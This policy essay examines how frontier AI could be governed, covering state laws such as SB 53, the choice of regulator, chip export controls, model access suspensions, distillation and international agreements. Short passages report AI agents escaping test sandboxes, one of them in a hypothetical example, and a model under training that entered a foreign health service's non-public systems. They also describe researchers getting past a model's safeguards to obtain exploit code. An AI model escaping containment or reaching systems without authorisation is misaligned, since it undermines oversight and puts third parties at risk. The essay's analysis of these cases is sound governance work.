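### Whether SB 53 is constitutional

Even if Congress does nothing, the Constitution limits what states can do. Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case, courts can still strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

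SB 53 should pass both tests. It treats a developer in San Francisco the same as one in Texas, and a few million dollars of paperwork is a small burden for companies that spend billions. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all the pork came from other states. But that law applied to meat sold in California. A limit on research computing would be harder to defend if it applied to a company that trained its models in Texas and sold nothing in California.

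The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is the bigger threat to SB 53. When a state orders Larch to publish something, it is regulating Larch's speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three tests a court might apply:

| Test | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |
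| *Central Hudson* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Few laws survive |

The two easier tests apply only to commercial speech, such as advertising and product information. Courts disagree about how broad that category is.

The case over AB 2013, California's AI training-transparency law, may provide the first guidance for AI. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised X.AI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. But he applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer*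 only for laws against misleading advertising. He also warned that X.AI might still win later.

The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It also argues that the law destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague, but those arguments are less of a threat to other disclosure laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Supporters of the law who spoke to Transformer in July thought the company would probably lose. But a broad ruling in its favour could undermine the disclosure duties in all three states' frontier laws.

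Whether SB 53 would survive in court depends on which part a company challenged. The requirement to state a model's intended uses and restrictions looks fairly safe because it is factual and closely connected to a product. A statement that two outside teams tested Larch-4 for three weeks is also factual. But SB 53 also requires Larch to assess catastrophic risk, which involves judgement. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that required online companies to "opine on and mitigate the risk" of children seeing harmful content, even though the companies would have sent their reports to the state in confidence. It has also rejected warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about whether those chemicals cause cancer, and experts also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI.

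California has a good answer, because SB 53 lets Larch choose its own tests and thresholds and doesn't make it repeat the state's opinion. The risks it covers are deaths and physical damage, not which ideas people should see. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a law on social media reports but suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. A safety framework mostly describes existing policies too.

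The summaries of risk from internal use may be the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because a model that Larch uses only for research has no customers to compare it with other models. A court that considered these summaries non-commercial might apply strict scrutiny. Legislators can make that less likely by asking for facts, such as how many agents Larch runs and how often they have escaped. The ban on retaliating against whistleblowers is much safer from challenge, because it regulates how Larch treats its employees and doesn't make Larch publish anything.

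### State experiments and fragmentation

States can try different rules and learn from each other. Illinois added audits to California's model, and New York gave an office the power to write rules. If the audits prove useless, the damage is limited, and if they work, Congress can copy them. States have also acted while Congress has repeatedly failed to agree.

The cost of complying with state laws depends more on how much they conflict than on how many there are. Suppose an annual safety report costs Larch $2 million. If 20 states accept the same report, Larch pays $2 million a year. If each state requires different tests and definitions, Larch could pay $40 million, more than 1% of its $3 billion revenue. Most differences fall between these extremes. Larch can meet several deadlines for reporting incidents by following the shortest, but it can't follow two laws if one requires it to publish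 a test that the other requires it to keep secret.

So far the three frontier laws are similar enough that fragmentation is a modest problem. Rules on hiring tools, health advice and deepfakes vary much more, yet the June draft would leave those in place and override the frontier laws. Its defenders could reply that a recruiter can follow local rules in each state, whereas Larch trains one model for the whole country. This is a fair argument for a national rule on development, but not for removing state rules before a national one works.

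Some tasks suit the federal government much better. The harm from a pathogen or a cyberattack would spread beyond California, so a state that benefits from a laboratory's taxes bears only part of the risk. States also lack most of the classified knowledge needed to test models for nuclear or biological dangers. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

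A federal floor therefore seems best for now. If the differences between state laws became expensive, Congress could override state duties one at a time, each only after a federal agency had begun enforcing an equivalent. For example, California's deadline for reporting incidents would end when a federal office was ready to receive the reports, but its whistleblower protections would stay until federal law matched them.

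### Six kinds of regulator

Congress hasn't agreed on a federal agency either. The Obernolte and Trahan bill relies on the Commerce Department, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal prefer the Energy Department, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security shutdown powers, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The table compares the main options, including those already in use elsewhere. Some of the staff and budget figures are approximate, and several bodies don't publish figures for their AI work.

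| Body | Legal powers | Staff and budget | Access to models | Independence | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | None over developers | Up to about $10 million in 2026 | Through voluntary agreements | Low; part of a department | Federal pay limits |
| White House task force | Coordinates agencies | No public figures | Through companies and member agencies | Very low | Can draw on member agencies |
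| California's emergency office | Receives reports; the attorney general sues | Over 1,000 staff, mostly for disasters | None; written summaries | Low; under the governor | State pay scales |
| New York's financial regulator | Writes rules and charges developers | Over 1,000 staff; AI office is new | None; statements and reports | Moderate; has its own funding | State pay scales |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, test and restrict models; the Commission fines | More than 125 staff, a minority on frontier safety | Can compel it | Moderate; part of the Commission | EU pay scales, mostly EU citizens |
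| New specialist agency | Whatever legislators grant | None yet | Could compel it | Potentially high | Could set its own pay |

CAISI has the most relevant experience in the American government, but its budget is small. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including equipment, a budget of $10 million pays for 33 people. Placing five evaluators at each of five laboratories would leave eight people for everything else. Britain's AISI has had about £66 million a year for similar work.

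CAISI's location in the Commerce Department also creates a conflict of interest, because the department's job includes promoting American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Giving CAISI binding powers without separating it from the department's commercial work would repeat part of that mistake. However, Trahan argues that Commerce would regulate AI "out in the open where the public can see it", unlike the security agencies.

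A weak form of the intelligence-led alternative already exists. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the White House's "Super Intelligence Force" includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's technology chief, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Gold reports that the force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. According to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026), a separate Justice Department group coordinates enforcement against AI misuse and is the department's main link to the force.

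This arrangement can bring together classified knowledge and senior officials quickly. But officials who report directly to the president are badly placed to resist him if he wants to punish one company or protect another. Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Secrecy makes political favouritism harder to detect, so the security agencies seem better suited to testing models for another regulator than to deciding which ones companies may release.

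California's emergency office can receive an urgent warning at any hour and organise a response, but it is much less suited to judging whether a model's virology test was good enough or deciding how much research computing a company may use. New York's Department of Financial Services is closer to what a frontier regulator should be. It inspects companies, and since 2017 it has required them to report many cyber incidents within 72 hours. Developers will also have to share the cost of its AI office, so it will depend less on the state budget. But the department's examiners know banks and insurers, so the AI office would need new specialists who can recognise a dangerous model.

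The EU AI Office has by far the strongest powers of any existing body, because it can test a model without the developer's agreement. It still needs enough technical staff to use those powers on several companies at once. As part of the Commission, it also answers to political leaders who negotiate trade with the United States, and Trump has threatened tariffs over EU digital rules.

A new agency could combine compulsory access, its own funding and its own pay scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had about 2,800 staff in 2025 and a budget of nearly a billion dollars, mostly from fees on the companies it regulates. An agency for a handful of AI developers could be far smaller, but it might still need years to hire people and write its first rules. Its independence would not be guaranteed. Congress designed the NRC to be independent, but Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in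 June 2025 without giving a reason.

Any of these bodies would struggle to hire. Ordinary federal salaries stop just below $200,000, and frontier developers can pay several times that. The June executive order on testing expanded a federal hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, according to the text in the Federal Register, but a faster application process doesn't raise salaries. Higher salaries should be affordable. Forty specialists at $600,000 each would cost $24 million a year, or $4.8 million for each of five developers. Anthropic spent about 2,000 times that on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. Congress already lets some financial regulators pay more than other agencies, so it could do the same for an AI regulator. New staff would also have to sell any shares in the companies they regulate, which may be difficult for people who come from a private laboratory.

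For the United States, the quickest sensible option is probably to give CAISI legal powers, funding from fees and its own pay scale, and to protect its test results from interference by the rest of the Commerce Department. Congress could move it into an independent agency later. Waiting for a perfect agency would keep the current informal system in place longer.

### Broad principles or detailed rules

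Legislators also have to decide how much detail to give the regulator. A principle describes the result a company must aim for, and a detailed rule tells the company what to do. A duty to contain agents during tests could take either form:

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Principle | A developer must take reasonable care to keep a model under test from reaching outside systems. |
| Detailed rule | A developer must block direct internet connections from the test machines, log all network traffic, have a person review every alert within 15 minutes, and report an escape within 24 hours. |

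Suppose Larch's agents escape through an internal server that downloads software updates. The agents never connected directly to the internet, so Larch didn't break the rule as long as it reviewed the alerts and reported the escape. Under the principle, the regulator could argue that a careful developer would have secured the server, but it would have to prove this against Larch's engineers, who know far more about the system than the regulator does.

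A regulator that knows less than the companies therefore has trouble with both detailed rules and broad principles. If it writes detailed rules, it may choose the wrong precautions or leave gaps that companies can exploit. Volkswagen knew how regulators tested diesel emissions, so it programmed millions of cars to recognise the test and pollute less during it. If the regulator relies on principles, it may accept weak explanations because it cannot tell what good practice looks like. Britain's Financial Services Authority favoured principles before the 2008 financial crisis, and its chief executive, Hector Sants, later admitted that the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

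Detailed rules suit duties that an official can check without understanding the model, such as keeping logs for five years, reporting an escape within 24 hours or letting an evaluator into the building. These rules also help the regulator learn. They give companies fair notice of their duties, which makes penalties easier to defend against a court claim that the law is too vague.

Principles work better than fixed rules for testing methods and safeguards, because these change too quickly for rules to keep up. But principles work only if companies have to justify their choices with evidence and the regulator has evaluators who can challenge that evidence. The EU's combination of broad duties in the AI Act and a detailed but voluntary Code of Practice is a reasonable compromise. A regulator can later turn a principle into a rule when incidents reveal a precaution that every developer should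 take, such as having outsiders test its sandboxes.

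## How developers, chips, models and rules cross borders

A government can enforce its rules on Larch only if Larch has something within its reach, such as staff, data centres, suppliers or customers. Larch could respond to a rule it dislikes by moving some of these elsewhere.

### Whether regulation drives developers away

AI companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and the company has since opened several European offices. No frontier developer seems to have left California because of SB 53. Elon Musk said in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to Texas, but he gave a California law about transgender pupils as the reason.

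Larch would not escape New York's RAISE Act or the EU's AI Act just by moving its head office to Texas. The RAISE Act covers models deployed in New York and the AI Act covers models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. To avoid them, Larch would also have to give up its customers in both places.

Training is easier to move than staff, and much of it already happens far from head office. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in xAI's Colossus cluster, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Anthropic is based in San Francisco, and Colossus is in Memphis, Tennessee. Developers choose such places mainly because they can get electricity and build quickly, but they could also very easily avoid a California law that covered only training inside the state.

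American export controls have moved some AI training out of China. Chinese companies that could not buy enough Nvidia chips at home began renting them in Southeast Asia. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train models on chips there.

So companies do move training when a rule denies them something essential. Having to publish safety plans is a much weaker reason to move. Similarly, a 2017 review by the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules had small effects on where companies invested, compared with factors such as skilled workers and closeness to customers. A strict cap on research computing might have a larger effect than SB 53 has had, because it would limit what Larch most wants to do.

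### Chips and rented computing power

The supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. American export law covers many foreign-made chips made with American technology, so the US government can block a sale between two companies outside the United States.

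The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although its policy has changed several times. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, covers the renting of computing power. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their parent company's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence.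 Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For the chips Larch rents:

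1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

Training Larch-4 on 750 chips would take about 28 years, so the threshold should stop a Chinese company from openly renting enough chips in one place for a frontier training run. The rule also counts data centres as one if they are networked to work as a unit. But a company might rent 700 chips from each of 20 unconnected centres. Although these chips would be hard to use for one large training run, the company could use them to run many separate experiments or serve its customers.

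Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) notes that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage over other data-centre operators in Thailand. The bureau has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

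Recent prosecutions suggest how companies get around such controls. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes alleged routes that used legitimate-looking companies, relabelled goods and shipments through Southeast Asia. On 8 December the Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Sam Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. He allegedly used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the smugglers showed American inspectors replica servers after sending the real ones to China. Some of the alleged customers had ties to the Chinese military.

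No court has ruled on these allegations, and prosecutions cannot show how much smuggling goes undetected. But the alleged trick with replica servers exposes an obvious weakness in inspections that only count boxes. An inspector could instead ask a server to complete a calculation that only the real chips could finish in time. Chips could also answer a signed message from a trusted computer nearby, which would limit how far away they could be:

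maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a computer in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. This check would not reveal who was using the chip, which matters more now that the rules cover renting.

### The June order on Fable and Mythos

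A developer that sells a model as a service can cut off a foreign customer at any time, and so can its government.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

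Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order could apply inside the United States because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested less capable models and found that many, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company also said the order had given no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but if its tests were right, the order kept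 very little from attackers that they couldn't get from other models.

The restrictions did not last long. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government more early access to its models and safeguards.

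The Commerce Department can withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out. The November chip rule abolished an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created but nobody had enforced. Developers therefore have no general test for predicting which model the department will restrict next.

Foreign governments took the episode as a warning. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "it is never a good idea to have one option", quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

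The immediate harm to Europe was probably small. AI Frontiers argued during the suspension that other models could do most of the same work and that few European public services yet depended on American ones. A three-week suspension would be much more serious for a hospital or power company that had built its security around a single model. European law would not help, because the EU can order a developer to take a model off its market but cannot make it supply one, let alone overrule an American export order.

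The order also weakened American influence. A government or company that fears losing access to a closed American model has more reason to use an open-weight model, probably a Chinese one, which neither its developer nor the US government can switch off.

### Open weights and distillation

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, so no government, not even China's, can now recall the model. By early December it was the leading open-weight model on one independent index, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka.

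Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data as a precaution, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October. The previous version had scored 33%, so the filtering reversed only about a sixth of the increase. A skilled user could also try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model. Filtering is still worthwhile for open-weight models because it is harder to undo than a safeguard the developer adds after training.

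Once a model's weights are public, a government can only regulate what people within its borders do with them. It could stop local cloud companies from hosting the model, keep it out of public services, or punish harmful uses. These measures would affect a bank much more than a criminal who runs the model on his own servers.

Distillation can move some of a model's abilities across a border even if the weights never leave the developer. If Larch charges $20 per million tokens, a foreign company can collect 5 billion tokens of Larch-4's answers for $100,000, while training Larch-4 cost about $370 million. Spread over 10,000 accounts, that is only 500,000 tokens each, which might look like the work of a busy programmer. The answers can save the company a lot of research, but it still has to train its own model, and the answers alone will not reproduce Larch-4.

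On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Their advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens across millions of interactions since late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agencies said the companies sent their requests by several routes, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In April the White House had accused mostly Chinese groups of using proxy accounts to avoid detection (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

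China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. It called distillation a neutral and common technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies, as reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

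Distillation is common, as the ministry says, and it is not illegal in itself. But the advisory also accuses the companies of disguising their access and breaking American developers' terms of use, which the ministry's defence of the technique does not address. It is unclear how much distillation has helped. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

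American developers could verify the identity of heavy users and share information about suspicious accounts. These measures would make distillation slower and more expensive, but a determined company could still buy access through intermediaries. They would also burden honest foreign customers, who already have reason to worry about losing access.

### Which rules spread

A law has extraterritorial reach when it applies to conduct or companies outside the territory of the government that made it. For example, the AI Act's preamble says that a developer selling a general-purpose model in Europe should have a policy for respecting EU copyright law even if it trained the model elsewhere.

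A rule can also spread because companies find it cheaper to follow it everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and gave five conditions for it. The table applies them to frontier AI in the EU:

| Bradford's condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| A large market | Yes; about 450 million people, many of them in rich countries |
| The capacity to write and enforce rules | Partly; the AI Office has strong powers but few specialists |
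| A willingness to set strict rules | Mostly; the EU's duties go further than those in the American states |
| Targets that cannot move out of reach | Yes for sales to Europeans; no for data centres and research |
| Products that are costly to vary by market | Yes for pretraining; usually no for release |

The last condition does the most to determine which duties will spread. Larch pretrains a model once and sells it in every market, so following a pretraining rule only for European customers would be expensive. But it can easily release the model in Texas in March and in France in June.

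Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose Larch-4 earns $1.5 billion a year worldwide after running costs, including $300 million from the EU. Consider two possible EU rules:

- A training rule requires Larch to remove dangerous biological material from the data and test the model during pretraining. This costs $40 million. Training a separate model for Europe would cost another $370 million.
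- A release rule requires a three-month outside review before Europeans can use the model. Waiting three months everywhere would cost Larch $375 million. Waiting only in Europe would cost $75 million, plus $10 million to block European users in the meantime.

The table shows how much better off Larch would be in the first year than if it left the EU:

| Larch's choice | Training rule | Release rule |
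|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | $260 million | −$75 million |
| Make a regional version or delay | −$110 million | $215 million |
| Leave the EU | 0 | 0 |

Larch would follow the training rule everywhere, so people in Texas would benefit from it too. It would follow the release rule only in Europe, where customers would get the model three months late. If the training rule cost more than $300 million, Larch would leave Europe. Rules on later training fall between the training and release rules, because fine-tuning a separate European version costs far less than pretraining one.

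In practice, companies facing regional rules have mostly delayed or restricted their products in that region. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in 2025, months after their American launch, and blamed EU competition law for the delay. Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU. No American developer is publicly known to have pretrained a separate frontier model for Europe.

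A country's rules on training can affect users abroad. Chinese developers train models to comply with the state's content rules, and the effects remain in the weights that people download in other countries. Users outside China found that DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer them, which shows that users can sometimes remove a rule's effects.

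Other governments may also copy a law, whatever companies do. CSIS doubts that copying explains why European and American rules on frontier AI are similar. It finds that the rules evolved together, with many of the same experts, campaigners and companies involved on both sides. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the report that shaped SB 53. Most of the American state bills took their compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which also influenced the EU's negotiators.

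This evidence suggests that governments without a huge market can shape rules elsewhere by producing a good draft early. It does not rule out European influence. The same experts could have carried ideas in either direction, and California's AB 1 would now adopt the EU's lower compute threshold.

### What countries without a leading developer can do

South Korea, Britain and Japan have strong AI researchers, but none has a company that competes with OpenAI or Anthropic at the frontier. They have taken different approaches to regulating foreign developers.

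South Korea has the most binding law of the three. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP may have to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for responding to safety incidents. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, whom officials can contact and hold responsible. Larch has enough revenue that it must appoint one if it serves Korean customers.

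A representative makes a foreign company easier to reach, but the penalties are tiny. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which Larch earns in about four minutes. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Losing Korean customers would matter much more to Larch than a fine, but to block the company, Korea would have to be willing to give up Larch-4.

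Developers may leave a smaller market if its rules cost too much to follow. Suppose the developer Larch earns $20 million a year in South Korea. It would leave rather than pay $40 million to comply with a training rule that only Korea had. But if the EU already required the same precautions, sending the evidence to Seoul as well might cost $200,000. A small country can therefore learn a lot by asking for reports that a developer already prepares for a larger market, with the right to ask follow-up questions.

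Britain has relied more on expertise. The government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but it has not given AISI the power to demand access to them. AISI has still become valuable to developers because it is good at testing. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and its results on OpenAI's models give British officials evidence of their own. Other countries could build similar institutes, perhaps specialising in one danger or in their own languages. But AISI's work did not protect British customers from the June order.

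Japan's AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025, mainly encourages AI research and use. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but the act has no penalties. Guidance may work fairly well on companies that want good relations with the Japanese government, but a developer with no office or large customers in Japan could ignore it.

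Governments also have leverage as customers. A health service could refuse to buy Larch-4 unless Larch gave the national testing institute early access and reported incidents promptly. It could also require its systems to work with a second model from another supplier, and practise switching between the two models. A contract that promised uninterrupted service would be much less useful, because Larch would still have to obey an American export order.

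A country with plenty of electricity could attach conditions to permits for large data centres. The operator might have to identify customers who rent more than 10,000 chips, keep records of large training runs and let inspectors check them. The government has to set these conditions early, since a company can easily choose another site before construction begins. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe could gain influence over American developers by hosting more of the computing they need, although high energy prices and slow planning make this difficult.

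Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands have another form of leverage over the United States, which cannot make enough advanced chips without their factories, machines and materials. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, mainly to slow China's progress. Using similar restrictions to protect access to American models would be much riskier. The restrictions would immediately hurt the exporting country's own companies, while American developers could keep using the chips they already had. A country that acted without the others would also face American retaliation alone.

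## What governments can do jointly

A country that restrains its own developers bears the whole burden but gets only part of the benefit, because a pathogen or an escaped AI agent can hurt people anywhere. Each country therefore has a reason to be less careful than it would like every country to be.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two countries each have a leading developer, and each government either requires caution or lets its developer race. Caution costs a country $30 billion a year in delayed products and lost sales. Each country that races adds $20 billion a year in expected catastrophic losses to both countries. The yearly losses are:

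| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A: $30 billion, B: $30 billion | A: $50 billion, B: $20 billion |
| **A races** | A: $20 billion, B: $50 billion | A: $40 billion, B: $40 billion |

Whatever B does, A loses $10 billion less by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and lose $40 billion each, although they would lose $30 billion each if both were cautious.

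If A learned that its racing cost its own people $35 billion instead of $20 billion, it would choose caution without any agreement. Otherwise the countries need one, and a bare promise is not enough, because each still gains $10 billion by breaking it. Suppose a country loses access to imported chips if inspectors catch it cheating, and that this costs it $25 billion. Cheating pays only if:

gain from cheating > chance of detection × penalty

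$10 billion > chance of detection × $25 billion

Inspectors therefore need to catch cheating at least 40% of the time. Verification also reassures each country that it is not in the worst position in the table, where it is the only one being careful. But a government that thought a head start was worth $100 billion would cheat even if detection were certain.

### Seven options

Governments can cooperate in ways that cost them almost nothing or in ways that limit what they may build. From lightest to heaviest, the main options are:

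| Option | What members give up | How others detect a breach | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Almost nothing | There is little to breach | International AI Safety Report; UN panel |
| Joint testing | Staff time and some secrecy about methods | Other institutes repeat the tests | A network of national institutes |
| Common incident reports | Secrecy about accidents | Victims, leaks, outside researchers | A voluntary OECD format; a US-China channel without published rules |
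| Mutual recognition of audits | The right to insist on a domestic auditor | Spot checks of foreign auditors | Apparently nothing for frontier models |
| Common standards enforced through trade or chips | Some exports, and the freedom to set weaker rules | Customs records and chip counts | Chip export controls, but not tied to safety rules |
| Inspection agency | Control over who enters data centres | Inspections | Nothing |
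| Treaty limiting development | The freedom to build the most capable models | Inspections and intelligence agencies | Nothing |

### Summits and the United Nations

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report.

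The most specific promises came from companies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers agreed to publish safety frameworks, which California later made compulsory. Governments at the Seoul summit said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but they don't seem to have agreed on any. The focus shifted to investment and access in Paris in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration, mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. More countries have signed the summit statements as the commitments on catastrophic risk have weakened. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in 2027.

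The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 experts who summarise research on AI without recommending policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither covers military AI. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

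The UN Security Council can impose binding duties, but the United States and China can each veto anything it proposes. On 23 September, Dario Amodei told the Security Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has written an AI treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable a model may become.

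### Joint tests, incident reports and audits

National testing institutes have done more practical work together than the summits have. In November 2024 they launched a network with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU. They have run the same tests on the same models and compared results. If Larch-4 fails a test in London and passes it in Singapore, the two institutes can find out whether one of them gave it too little time or worse tools. The network cannot make Larch hand over a model, though, and China is not a member.

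Common incident reports would help countries where AI developed abroad causes harm. In June 2026, an OpenAI model under internal training and evaluation entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia cannot easily investigate a laboratory in San Francisco, and California's definition of a critical safety incident was not written with Australian agencies in mind.

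Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could affect them. A similar convention for AI could require notice whenever a model enters a system in another country without permission, even if it does no damage. Members would have to share some information they might otherwise keep secret, but they would not have to give up any capability.

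Mutual recognition would let Larch use one audit in several countries. American and European medicine regulators rely on each other's factory inspections, after years of checking that the other side's inspectors were good enough. It is too early for mutual recognition of AI audits, because Illinois's audits have not begun and auditors have no common standard. Recognition without a standard would encourage Larch to choose the country with the most lenient auditors.

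### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that talks on AI resumed in September 2026, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

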